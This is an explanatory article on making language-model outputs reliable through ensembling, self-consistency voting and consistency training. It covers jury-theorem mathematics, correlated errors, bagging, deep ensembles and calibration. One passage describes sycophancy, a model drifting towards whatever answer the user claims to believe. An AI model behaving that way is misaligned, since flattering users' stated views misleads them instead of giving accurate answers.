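# Ensembling, self-consistency voting and consistency training for reliable AI outputs

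## Reliability, consistency and accuracy: what is being measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most models pick each next word partly at random, so the same question asked twice can get two different answers. Rewording the question or adding an irrelevant remark can also change the answer. Ensembling, self-consistency voting and consistency training are techniques for reducing this instability. Ensembling combines several answers into one, whether they come from different models, different wordings of the question or repeated runs. Self-consistency voting is a form of ensembling in which one model works through a question several times and the most frequent final answer is selected. Consistency training changes the model itself so that it behaves similarly across inputs that differ only in ways that should not matter.

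People use these techniques to get reliable answers, and "reliable" covers two properties that don't always occur together: accuracy, which is how often the answers are right, and consistency, which is how often they are the same. The techniques act directly on consistency. Whether they also improve accuracy depends mostly on whether the model's most common answer was already right.

### How a model arrives at an answer

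A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. In the version that Xiao and Zhu (2026) give in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook, the probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

where uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all the candidate tokens, and T is the temperature. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores and a high one flattens them. Take three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. The top token gets 67% of the probability at T = 1, 87% at T = 0.5 and 51% at T = 2.

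A decoding method then chooses a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. The formula approaches this as T shrinks towards zero, so people also call it "temperature 0". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding the unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats until the output is complete.

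A sample is one complete output drawn at random for a given prompt. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over every text it could write. Voting methods depend on the probability of a final answer, which is the total probability of all the outputs that end in that answer.

The distinction matters because of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In an illustration from Xiao and Zhu, a model asked directly for the average of 2, 4 and 9 replies 6. Given a worked example, it adds the numbers to get 15, divides by three and replies 5. Users once had to prompt for this behaviour, but it is built into some recent models. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, thinking is always on in both models, and each model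 adjusts how much it does.

When a model reasons before answering, many different texts can lead to the same answer, and the most likely line of reasoning may not lead to the most likely answer. Suppose a model starts a problem by method X with probability 40%, method Y with 35% and method Z with 25%, and that X always ends in 12 while Y and Z always end in 15. Greedy decoding follows X and returns 12, but 60% of samples would end in 15. Majority voting is meant to find this modal answer, which is the one the model would give most often if sampled without limit.

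Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, but it does not reliably eliminate variation between runs. It is often unavailable. AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5*, for a model launched in June 2026, requires the temperature to be 1.0 or left unset. Where greedy decoding is available, outputs still vary. Computers store numbers to limited precision, and rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which varies with traffic, can change that order. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this shifts the last digits of the token probabilities, so the top two tokens can swap places when they are nearly tied.

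In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. Both are correct. Texts can differ in wording and still give the same answer, so the count of 80 overstates the problem. Once the researchers had rewritten the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts matched. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a workload in a separate test.

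### What training changes

Unlike temperature and decoding rules, training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. This changes the distribution that every later answer is drawn from. Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it for the behaviour they want. Most fine-tuning takes one of two forms.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of an input x and a desired output y. It adjusts the weights θ to make the desired outputs more probable, by maximising the sum of log p_θ(y | x) over the pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own outputs instead of being given desired ones. A reward function scores them, and training raises the expected score, which makes the kinds of output that score well more likely.

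Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that both objectives score each input separately, so neither compares the answer to a question with the answer to its paraphrase. They propose adding a function φ that takes two related inputs with their two outputs and returns 0 if the outputs are consistent and −1 if they are not. In the simplest version, training maximises the ordinary objective plus λ times the expected value of φ, where λ sets how much consistency counts. The ordinary objective is still needed because a model trained only to be consistent across paraphrases could succeed by answering "yes" to everything.

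### Three sources of variation

A model's answer can change when the model is sampled again, when the question is reworded, or when the prompt contains irrelevant material. These causes need different remedies.

Repeated samples from one fixed prompt differ because of random token choice and the numerical effects just described. Self-consistency voting addresses this variation, but not the effect of the prompt itself, which is the same for every vote.

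Rewording a question shifts the whole distribution of answers, so the most likely answer may change. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, isolated this effect by using deterministic decoding and varying only the phrasing. They had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases, discarded those too close to the original wording, and checked the rest for equivalent meaning with a second prompt and a separate entailment model. Human annotators judged that 92–98% of about 1,250 sampled pairs had exactly the same meaning, so real differences in meaning may explain a little of the measured instability, but not much. The remedies are training on paraphrases, combining answers across wordings (prompt ensembles), and calibration corrections. These corrections adjust the answer probabilities to cancel any bias towards particular answers, such as option A, that the model has before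 it is given the question. This bias often depends on the layout of the prompt.

Irrelevant cues are different because they push a model's answers in a particular direction. The standard example is sycophancy, where a model drifts towards whatever the user claims to believe. If "I think the answer is B" appears before a question, every sample comes from a distribution tilted towards B, so voting over fifteen samples doesn't remove the tilt. The usual remedy is consistency training, which teaches the model to respond to the prompt with the cue (the wrapped prompt) as it would to the prompt without it (the clean prompt).

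Voting across different models has another target again, the errors peculiar to one model, which can survive any amount of resampling and rewording.

### Measures of consistency and accuracy

In an invented example, two models are asked how many minutes a train journey lasts if the train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:05. The right answer is 135. Each model answers five wordings of the question, three times per wording.

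| Wording | Model A, three samples | A correct | Model B, three samples | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135, 135, 135 | 3 of 3 | 255, 255, 255 | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | 135, 135, 145 | 2 of 3 | 255, 255, 255 | 0 of 3 |
| 3 | 135, 255, 135 | 2 of 3 | 255, 255, 255 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 255, 255, 135 | 1 of 3 | 255, 255, 255 | 0 of 3 |
| 5 | 135, 135, 135 | 3 of 3 | 255, 255, 255 | 0 of 3 |

Mean accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct. It is 73% (11 of 15) for Model A and zero for Model B. Agreement is the share of outputs that give the most common final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Across all 15 outputs, Model A's agreement is also 73%, but it matches the accuracy figure only because A's most common answer is correct. A's agreement rises to 80% when it is calculated separately for each wording and then averaged. The difference is the disagreement that appears only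 when the wording changes.

Spread across prompts is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst wordings. For Model A it is 67 percentage points, from 100% to 33%. The strict score counts a question only if the model answers every wording of it correctly. With three samples per wording, a reasonable rule is to take the majority answer for each. Model A fails on wording 4, so its strict score on this question is zero, even though a majority vote over all 15 outputs would return 135.

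Model B has 100% agreement, so it is the better model if judged only on consistency. But its answer, 255, is wrong every time because it subtracts 1450 from 1705 as though clock times were ordinary numbers. A vote over its outputs would also return 255. This is systematic error, which more samples do not remove. More samples do reduce sampling error, which occurs when a vote is too small to find the modal answer.

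Some published measures give Model B a high score by design. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as web browsers and databases. They ran each task five times and scored its outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and an even split scores 0. This is defensible because an operator can plan around an agent that fails on the same tasks every time, but not one that fails at random. But the score has to be read alongside accuracy. Across 15 models and 24 months of releases, Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose faster, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

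Real models can come close to Model B's profile. Faghih and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. On average, 98.4% of its responses to different wordings of a question received the same grade, but its accuracy was 0.9%. It mostly declined to answer, which is more benign than consistently repeating a falsehood. The 98.4% also somewhat overstates its consistency, because the grades were "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so two different wrong answers counted as agreeing. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, agreement for Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest model they tested, was 84.0% when the researchers compared whether answers were right or wrong, and 66.7% when they compared the actual numbers.

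Consistent answers can still be wrong, and a model's average accuracy can stay the same even when rewording changes which questions it gets right. Over 13 models and four benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues found that rewording usually moved average accuracy by 5 points or less. Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, both on the original wordings and by majority vote over all wordings. Yet the vote and the original answer received different grades on 23% of the questions, with the gains and losses cancelling out. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording as a ratio of average accuracies, capped at 1, so this model would score 1.

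GPT-4.1's results on TruthfulQA show how much the measures can differ. It scored 76.3% on the original wordings and 73.7% averaged over all wordings. Its strict score was 58.5%, but it answered 85.7% of the questions correctly in at least one wording. If every question had the same 73.7% chance of a correct answer and each wording were an independent draw, the model would answer only 54% of questions correctly in both of two wordings, and fewer if there were more wordings. The actual strict score is higher, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. For the other 14.3% of questions, no wording produced a right answer, so voting over those wordings cannot produce one either.

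Strict scores also fall for any model as the number of wordings grows. If a model answers each wording correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, its strict score is 77% with five wordings and 60% with ten. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same number of wordings.

All of these measures depend on a program that extracts the final answer from the text. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored the same set of one model's GSM8K outputs with three plausible extraction rules, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. Extraction also affects voting, because a misread answer still counts as a vote, and votes for "0.25" and "1/4" are counted separately unless the program treats them as equal.

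### Paying at every query or once in training

Voting and prompt ensembles use more computation on each question without changing the model. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, so a 2,000-token response costs ten cents and fifteen of them cost $1.50. Running the samples in parallel limits the extra waiting time but doesn't lower the cost. These methods need no access to the weights, and the user can save the extra votes for questions that matter and stop whenever the gain looks too small. Calibration corrections cost much less per question, but they need the answer probabilities as well as the text.

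The expense of consistency training comes up front. Somebody has to build the paired prompts, run the fine-tuning and check that the model hasn't got worse in other ways, but afterwards each question needs only one response again. If a training run cost $14,000 and made the fourteen extra samples in the example unnecessary, it would pay for itself after 10,000 questions. This assumes that one answer from the trained model is as good as fifteen votes from the old one, which has to be measured. Training errors also spread more widely than voting errors, which affect one answer at a time, because a model trained towards the wrong answer gives it to everyone who asks.

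## Why voting and averaging reduce errors, and where they stop

Whether fifteen samples are worth fifteen times the price of one depends mostly on how often the model gets that particular question right. Most of what voting over samples can and can't do follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, a 1785 result about majority decisions, or from later work on the theorem's assumptions.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

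The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the modern statement of the jury theorem. A group of n people, with n odd to rule out ties, votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Each person is right with the same probability p, which is above one half. The votes are independent, meaning that learning whether one voter is right doesn't change the chances for any other. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

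The majority is right when at least (n + 1)/2 of the votes are right, which has probability

M(n) = Σₖ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. If each vote is right 60% of the time, three votes give a right majority 65% of the time, five give 68%, 25 give 85% and 101 give 98%. If each vote is right only 40% of the time, the same formula gives 32% for five votes and 15% for 25, so voting makes things worse.

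To see why one half is the dividing line, suppose that n people have voted and two more arrive. The newcomers can change the result only if the margin was a single vote. They rescue a wrong majority if the right answer was one vote behind and both of them are right. They spoil a right majority if the right answer was one vote ahead and both of them are wrong. Subtracting the probability of spoiling from the probability of rescuing gives

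M(n + 2) − M(n) = C(n, m) [p(1 − p)]ᵐ (2p − 1), where m = (n + 1)/2

Every factor on the right is positive except possibly (2p − 1), so each extra pair of votes helps when p is above one half and hurts when it is below.

The number of votes needed also depends on how far each vote's accuracy is above 50%. A 95% chance of a correct majority requires seven votes when each is right 80% of the time, about 65 at 60%, and about 270 at 55%. Near 50%, halving the distance roughly quadruples the number of votes needed.

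### More than two answers

Most questions people ask a language model have more than two possible answers, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes. It only has to be more common than any single wrong answer. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 40% and six wrong answers have 10% each. If ties are broken at random, one sample is right 40% of the time, a vote over three samples 47%, and a vote over five 60%.

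*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical study of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, gives an upper bound on the chance that the vote fails in this case. If the right answer is more probable than each wrong answer by at least θ, that chance is at most the number of wrong answers times exp(−nθ²/2), where n is the number of samples. In the example θ is 0.3, so a vote over 100 samples fails at most 7% of the time.

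Voting can also fail when the wrong answers concentrate on one option. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, prove that as the number of samples grows, the vote converges to the model's most likely answer. They call a question easy if that answer is right and hard if it is wrong. One of their hard examples is a fact-checking question with four options, on which GPT-3.5 gave the right answer 34% of the time and one particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so with enough samples the vote settles on the wrong answer. If the other 66% had been divided evenly among the three wrong options, each would have had 22%, and the right answer would have won with the same 34%.

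When a question has many possible answers, taking more votes can first raise and then lower the chance of getting it right. Suppose the right answer has 30% of the probability, one wrong answer has 31%, and the remaining 39% is spread over 39 other answers. A vote over a few samples mainly eliminates the scattered answers, which helps both leading answers. The right answer's chance of winning rises from 30% with one sample to 33% with three and about 45% with a hundred. With many more samples, the wrong answer's small lead increasingly decides the vote. The right answer's chance drops to about 34% at a thousand samples and keeps falling towards zero.

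### Systematic error and sampling error

For questions with two answers, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split a vote's error exactly into systematic error and sampling error. They needed the result to analyse a method that trains a model on its own majority votes, but it applies to any vote. Let B be 1 if the modal answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the probability that a vote over n samples misses the modal answer. The probability U that the vote is wrong is then

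U = B + (1 − 2B)V

B is the systematic error and V is the sampling error. On an easy question, B is 0 and U = V, so removing the sampling error removes all the error. On a hard question, B is 1 and U = 1 − V. The vote is then right only when it differs from the modal answer, so reducing the sampling error makes it wrong more often. This equality holds only when there are two possible answers. With more, a vote that differs from a wrong modal answer may still be wrong.

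Sampling error falls at least exponentially with the number of votes. If p is the probability that one sample is right, Wang and colleagues show that

V ≤ exp(−2n(p − ½)²)

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws can stray from its expected value. The bound is loose. For p = 0.6 and 25 votes, it guarantees only that V is below 61%, while the true value is 15%. With 500 votes, however, it guarantees that V is below 1 in 20,000.

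As the number of votes grows, the error rate over a set of questions approaches the share of questions whose modal answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues show that if every question's p is at least γ away from one half, the vote's average error is within exp(−2nγ²) of this share. Real question sets will usually include some questions with p very close to one half, and the vote can take much longer to settle on those than on the rest.

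Taking more votes also can't show whether the most common answer to a question is wrong. On a question with two possible answers, a model that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 20% of the time are equally likely to produce an 80–20 split. Telling them apart requires outside information, such as a set of questions with known answers.

### A mixture of easy and hard questions

A benchmark score averages over all the questions, so gains on some can hide losses on others. In an invented benchmark of two-choice questions, 60% of the questions are easy, and the model answers each of these correctly 80% of the time. It answers each of the remaining questions correctly 30% of the time.

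| Votes | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.216 | 0.624 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.163 | 0.630 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.126 | 0.630 |
| 15 | 0.996 | 0.050 | 0.617 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 0.017 | 0.607 |
| No limit | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.600 |

Average accuracy rises by three percentage points and then falls back to where it started. Someone who compared only the first and last rows would conclude that voting had no effect, although it changed the expected result on every question. Accuracy on every hard question is already lower with three votes than with one.

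The average rises and then falls because accuracy levels off sooner on the easy questions. Their starting accuracy of 0.8 is further from one half than the hard questions' 0.3. The first few votes bring large gains on the easy questions, but by seven votes the model is right on 97% of them and more votes can add little, while accuracy on the hard questions can still fall by 13 percentage points.

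The two-newcomer formula gives the point at which adding votes starts to lower the average. Going from n votes to n + 2 raises the average by 0.6 × C(n, m) × 0.16ᵐ × 0.6 through the easy questions and lowers it by 0.4 × C(n, m) × 0.21ᵐ × 0.4 through the hard ones. The ratio of gain to loss is 2.25 × (0.16/0.21)ᵐ, which is 1.71 from one vote to three, 1.31 from three to five, and just under 1 from five to seven. The average is therefore highest at five votes, though only slightly higher than at seven.

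Chen and colleagues use the same recurrence to derive a formula for the best number of votes. If a share α of the questions is easy with accuracy p₁ and the rest are hard with accuracy p₂, and if accuracy rises before it falls, the best number is about

n* = 2 log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

For the invented benchmark, this gives 5.96, which is between the nearly tied values of five and seven. They also observed the rise and fall in practice with GPT-3.5 on 500 fact-checking questions.

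Accuracy can also fall before it rises as votes are added. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, it rose and then fell for a mixture of easy and hard questions with single-vote accuracies of 0.85 and 0.4, but fell and then rose when those accuracies were 0.65 and 0.1. In the second mixture, single-vote accuracy was further from 0.5 on the hard questions than on the easy ones, so voting lowered accuracy on the hard questions quickly and raised it on the easy ones more slowly. A trial with three or five votes could therefore be a misleading guide to the effect of using fifty.

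Using the same number of votes for every question also loses much of the possible benefit. If the user could tell the easy questions from the hard ones, voting without limit on the easy ones and taking a single sample on the hard ones would give an average of 0.72, compared with 0.63 for the best uniform vote. The user would need to know how difficult each question is, which can't be worked out from the average score.

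### When votes are correlated

Repeated samples from one model on one prompt meet the jury theorem's assumption of independent votes. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that each sample is a fresh draw from the same distribution if the model, prompt and settings stay fixed. Once p, the probability that a sample answers the question correctly, is known, one sample's failure gives no further information about whether the next will fail. This can stop being true if the prompt, the model version or the way the server runs the model changes.

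Errors are correlated when we look across questions. If we pick a question from the invented benchmark without knowing whether it is easy or hard, the chance that a sample is wrong is 40%. But if the first sample is wrong, there is a 70% chance that the question is hard, and the chance that the next sample is also wrong rises to 55%. The samples tend to fail together because they share a question, even though they don't influence each other.

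The effect on an average is easy to derive. Let Xᵢ be 1 if vote i is right and 0 if it is wrong. If p̄ is the average accuracy over all questions, each Xᵢ has variance σ² = p̄(1 − p̄). If every pair of votes has correlation r, each pair has covariance rσ². The variance of the average X̄ adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances and divides by n²:

Var(X̄) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

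If the votes are independent, r is zero and the variance is σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as votes are added. If they are positively correlated, the variance levels off at rσ². The same algebra applies to averages of numerical estimates. Averaging reduces their random scatter to the extent that the errors are independent, but does not change any shared bias.

Setting the correlated variance equal to σ²/n_eff, the variance of n_eff independent votes, gives the effective number of votes:

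n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, this approaches 1/r. At r = 0.1, ten votes concentrate as sharply as 5.3 independent ones, a hundred as sharply as 9.2, and a thousand as sharply as 9.9. Aksu also relates r to the spread in accuracy. When votes are independent apart from the circumstances they share, r is the variance of p across those circumstances divided by p̄(1 − p̄). In the invented benchmark, the variance of p is 0.06 and p̄(1 − p̄) is 0.24, so r is 0.25 and the votes never concentrate more sharply than four independent ones, however many samples are drawn.

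The effective number of votes describes how much the share of right votes varies from question to question, but it doesn't predict the majority's accuracy. Suppose half the questions had an accuracy of 0.9 and half had 0.6. Then r would be 0.12 and the effective number of votes could never exceed 8.3, yet the majority would approach 100% accuracy as votes were added, because accuracy would be above 0.5 on every question.

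Sasahara and colleagues construct a case in which correlation slightly improves the majority vote. Three voters are all right 50% of the time, exactly two are right 30% of the time, and all three are wrong the remaining 20%. Each voter is right 70% of the time, and the correlation is about 0.52. The majority is right 80% of the time, compared with 78.4% for three independent voters of the same accuracy. The majority does better here because many of the errors fall in the same cases, and a third wrong vote does no further harm once two voters are wrong.

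Within a single question r is zero, so a thousand samples count as a thousand, not ten, and they locate the modal answer as precisely as the jury theorem predicts. The formula's ceiling matters when the aim is to find out what is true across a range of questions, including some where the model's most common answer is wrong.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how much voting will help, because the gain depends on how accuracy varies across questions. In a calculation by Sasahara and colleagues, 14 votes on questions with two possible answers give 94% accuracy if a single vote has a 0.7 chance of being right on every question. If that chance is 0.51 on half the questions and 0.89 on the other half, the average is still 0.7, but 14 votes give only 76%. Voting soon corrects nearly all the errors on the 0.89 questions, but it improves accuracy very slowly on the 0.51 questions.

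### The floor that shared causes set

Condorcet's original theorem does not account for why a group might err together, but later versions do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses. If a convincing witness lies, most jurors may reach the wrong verdict, and enlarging the jury then makes a wrong majority more likely. The votes are independent only when all such common causes are held fixed, but the theorem also requires jurors to be right more often than not. That may well be true across all trials, but it is unlikely to be true for every body of evidence, since some evidence is misleading.

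For a language model, holding the common causes fixed means fixing the model and the exact prompt. The samples are then independent, but on some prompts they are mostly wrong. With two possible answers, the error of an unlimited vote is

P(p < ½) + ½ P(p = ½)

where p is the accuracy of one vote under the circumstances that all the voters share. In words, this is the chance that those circumstances mislead the voters, plus half the chance that they leave the voters evenly divided. The invented benchmark has a floor of 40%. Aksu shows that the floor is above zero whenever shared circumstances can push the whole group below one half, and that no amount of repetition removes it.

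Voting can still be useful when there is a floor of this kind. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a jury theorem in which "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups", provided that accuracy above one half is at least as common as accuracy the same distance below it. The invented benchmark fails this condition because 40% of its questions have an accuracy of 0.3 and none have 0.7.

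If the model's accuracy on the easy questions dropped from 0.8 to 0.7, the condition would hold. Average accuracy would start lower, at 0.54, and climb steadily towards the same limit of 0.60. The weaker model would gain more from voting, even though both models have the same modal answers. The gain from voting therefore can't be used to rank models, since a model that gains little may have less sampling error to remove.

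Shared causes also make agreement weaker evidence of accuracy. In the invented benchmark, five samples that all agree are right about 75% of the time. Treating them as five independent voters, each right 60% of the time, would give an estimate of 88%. Assuming independence can also greatly understate how often a panel is unanimously wrong, which a user cannot distinguish from a panel that is unanimously right. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of 14 voters who were each right 70% of the time. With independent votes, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in twenty million. When the voters' success depended partly on a common random factor, with a correlation of 0.2 between the underlying scores, all 14 were wrong on about one question in 2,000.

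Voting among models lowers the error floor only if different questions mislead different models. Suppose three models each have a wrong modal answer on 40% of two-way questions. If all three are wrong on the same questions, a vote among their modal answers is also wrong 40% of the time. If each model's hard questions are independent of the others', the vote is wrong 35% of the time, as the jury theorem predicts when the voters are models instead of samples. Real models are likely to fall somewhere between these cases. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* that systems built on language models often share training data and prompts, so they can reach the same wrong answer by the same route.

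## Ensembles in classical machine learning: bagging, deep ensembles and test-time augmentation

Models trained in the same way on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the gain from combining them. Researchers were working on this problem well before large language models existed. Bagging trains each model on a different random sample of the training data. Deep ensembles train each model from different random initial weights. Test-time augmentation runs a single model on several altered versions of the same input.

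### Bagging and random forests

*Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) introduced bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating". The procedure draws N cases at random, with replacement, from a training set of N cases, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. It trains a model on this resample, then repeats the process, typically for a total of 25 to 50 models. It averages the models' predictions if the target is a number and takes a majority vote if it is a category. The chance that a given case appears in a resample is 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 63% for large N, so each model misses more than a third of the data.

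Breiman mostly bagged decision trees, which sort a case through a sequence of tests on its features. Changing a few training cases can change the test at the top of a tree, and with it everything below. Breiman calls learning methods of this kind unstable, and they are the ones that benefit. Let y be the right value for some input, φ the prediction of a model trained on a random training set, and φ_A the average of φ over all such sets. Then

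E(y − φ)² = (y − φ_A)² + Var(φ)

The left side is the expected squared error of one model, and (y − φ_A)² is the squared error of the averaged prediction. Averaging removes the variance but leaves the systematic error unchanged. If the predictions hardly change from one training set to another, averaging reduces the error very little.

On eleven classification data sets, bagging cut the trees' error rate by 6% to 77%. One data set was simulated, so Breiman knew that no method could get below 14% error on it. On that data set, a single tree misclassified 29.1% of cases, ten bagged trees 21.8%, 25 trees 19.4%, and 50 or 100 trees 19.3%. Bagging did nothing for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a new case the label of the most similar training case. The vote can change only if that training case is missing from at least half of the resamples, and with 100 resamples the chance of this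 is well under 1%.

Resampling one training set only approximates drawing new ones, and with a stable method it can make predictions slightly worse. Voting on categories can also reduce accuracy when most trees choose the less likely class, as in Condorcet's theorem. Suppose that 90% of cases with certain features belong to class 1, and that 60% of trees predict class 1 for them. One tree is then right 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), and a vote over many trees is right 90% of the time, which is the best possible. If only 40% of the trees predicted class 1, one tree would be right 42% of the time and the vote only 10%.

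Bagged trees still resemble each other because a feature that predicts well in the full data set usually does so in every resample and ends up near the top of most trees. In *Random Forests* (2001), Breiman added more randomness by letting each tree choose only from a random subset of the features at each branching point. This makes individual trees a little worse but less alike. Their average can still improve because, by the variance formula, the variance of an average of many trees levels off at rσ². If the restriction raised each tree's variance σ² from 1 to 1.2 but lowered the correlation r between trees from 0.5 to 0.3, this limit would drop from 0.5 to 0.36.

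### Deep ensembles

Bagging suits neural networks less well. They generally improve with more data, so training each one on 63% of the distinct cases hurts them. They also differ from each other without bagging, because training starts from random weights and can end in many different solutions. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, therefore trained every network on the whole data set and varied only the starting weights and the order of the examples. In their experiments, adding bagging made performance worse.

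The deep ensembles method trains several networks separately (five by default), runs each new input through all of them, and averages the probabilities they give to each class. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, one network misclassified 22.2% of test images. Two networks together misclassified 20.5%, five 19.1% and ten 18.7%.

Averaging probabilities uses information that voting discards. If three networks choosing between cat and dog give "cat" probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, a majority vote picks dog, but the average favours cat at 0.57. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) explains why the averaged prediction's Brier score is never worse than the average of its members' scores. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and what actually happened. The improvement equals the variance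 of the members' predictions.

The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy. Suppose the picture shows a cat and the three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. Two of the three are right, but the average probability is 0.43, so the ensemble predicts "dog". Its Brier score is still better than the members' average score (0.64 against 0.75; lower is better).

### Confidence on unfamiliar data

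Much of the interest in deep ensembles comes from how they behave on inputs unlike the training data. A single network often remains very confident on such inputs while its accuracy drops. Separately trained networks tend to disagree more on them, so averaging their predictions lowers the confidence. If one network gives 95% to "cat" and another gives 95% to "dog", neither class averages more than about 50%.

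Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested this at scale in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths to images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller set with ten categories. They also scrambled some of the features in a data set of advertisement clicks. Their main measure of confidence was expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. A value of 0.10 means that confidence was off by about ten percentage points on average.

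The table gives the median calibration error over the altered versions of each data set. Temperature scaling adjusts a single network's confidence to fit ordinary held-out examples. Dropout here means running one network many times with random parts switched off and averaging the results.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.072 | 0.113 |
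| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.085 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.100 |

Ensembles also had the highest accuracy on the distorted images, and most of their benefit came from the first five networks. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary images and mild distortions but got worse on strong ones, because it had been tuned on ordinary images. On the advertising data, the ensemble was no better calibrated than one network, though it ranked the examples better.

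Every method got worse as the data differed more from the training set. In a harder test, Ovadia and colleagues mixed DNA sequences from familiar bacteria with sequences from bacteria absent from training. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions they made with at least 90% confidence were right.

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) offered an explanation for why random starts work so well. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of its error. If each possible setting of the weights is a location in a landscape, and the loss is the height there, training moves the network downhill into a valley. Networks trained from different random starts ended up in different valleys, where they were about equally accurate but disagreed on many individual images. Versions saved at different points of one training run made much more similar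 predictions. So did variants made by perturbing one finished network, even when their weights were far apart.

On kinds of images absent from training, predictions diverged by 0.384 between independent runs and by 0.153 between versions from a single run. Even networks from independent runs did not make fully independent errors. By Fort and colleagues' formula, two classifiers that are each 90% accurate on ten classes would disagree on about 19% of images if their errors were unrelated, and the real networks disagreed less than that.

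### Would one larger network do as well?

An ensemble of four networks takes about four times as much compute to train and run as one network, and that compute could be used for a single larger network instead. Abe and colleagues argue that the larger network can provide everything the ensemble does. They compared four copies of an image network, ResNet-18, with one wider network of similar accuracy. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. They also tended to improve on the same images, and the correlation between their gains was 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones.

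Abe and colleagues also questioned whether disagreement between networks is especially useful for detecting unfamiliar data. The networks disagreed more on shifted images, but only about as much as their individual uncertainty would predict. Accuracy on ordinary images predicted accuracy on shifted images in nearly the same way for single networks and ensembles, so ensembles were no more robust than their higher accuracy on ordinary images would suggest.

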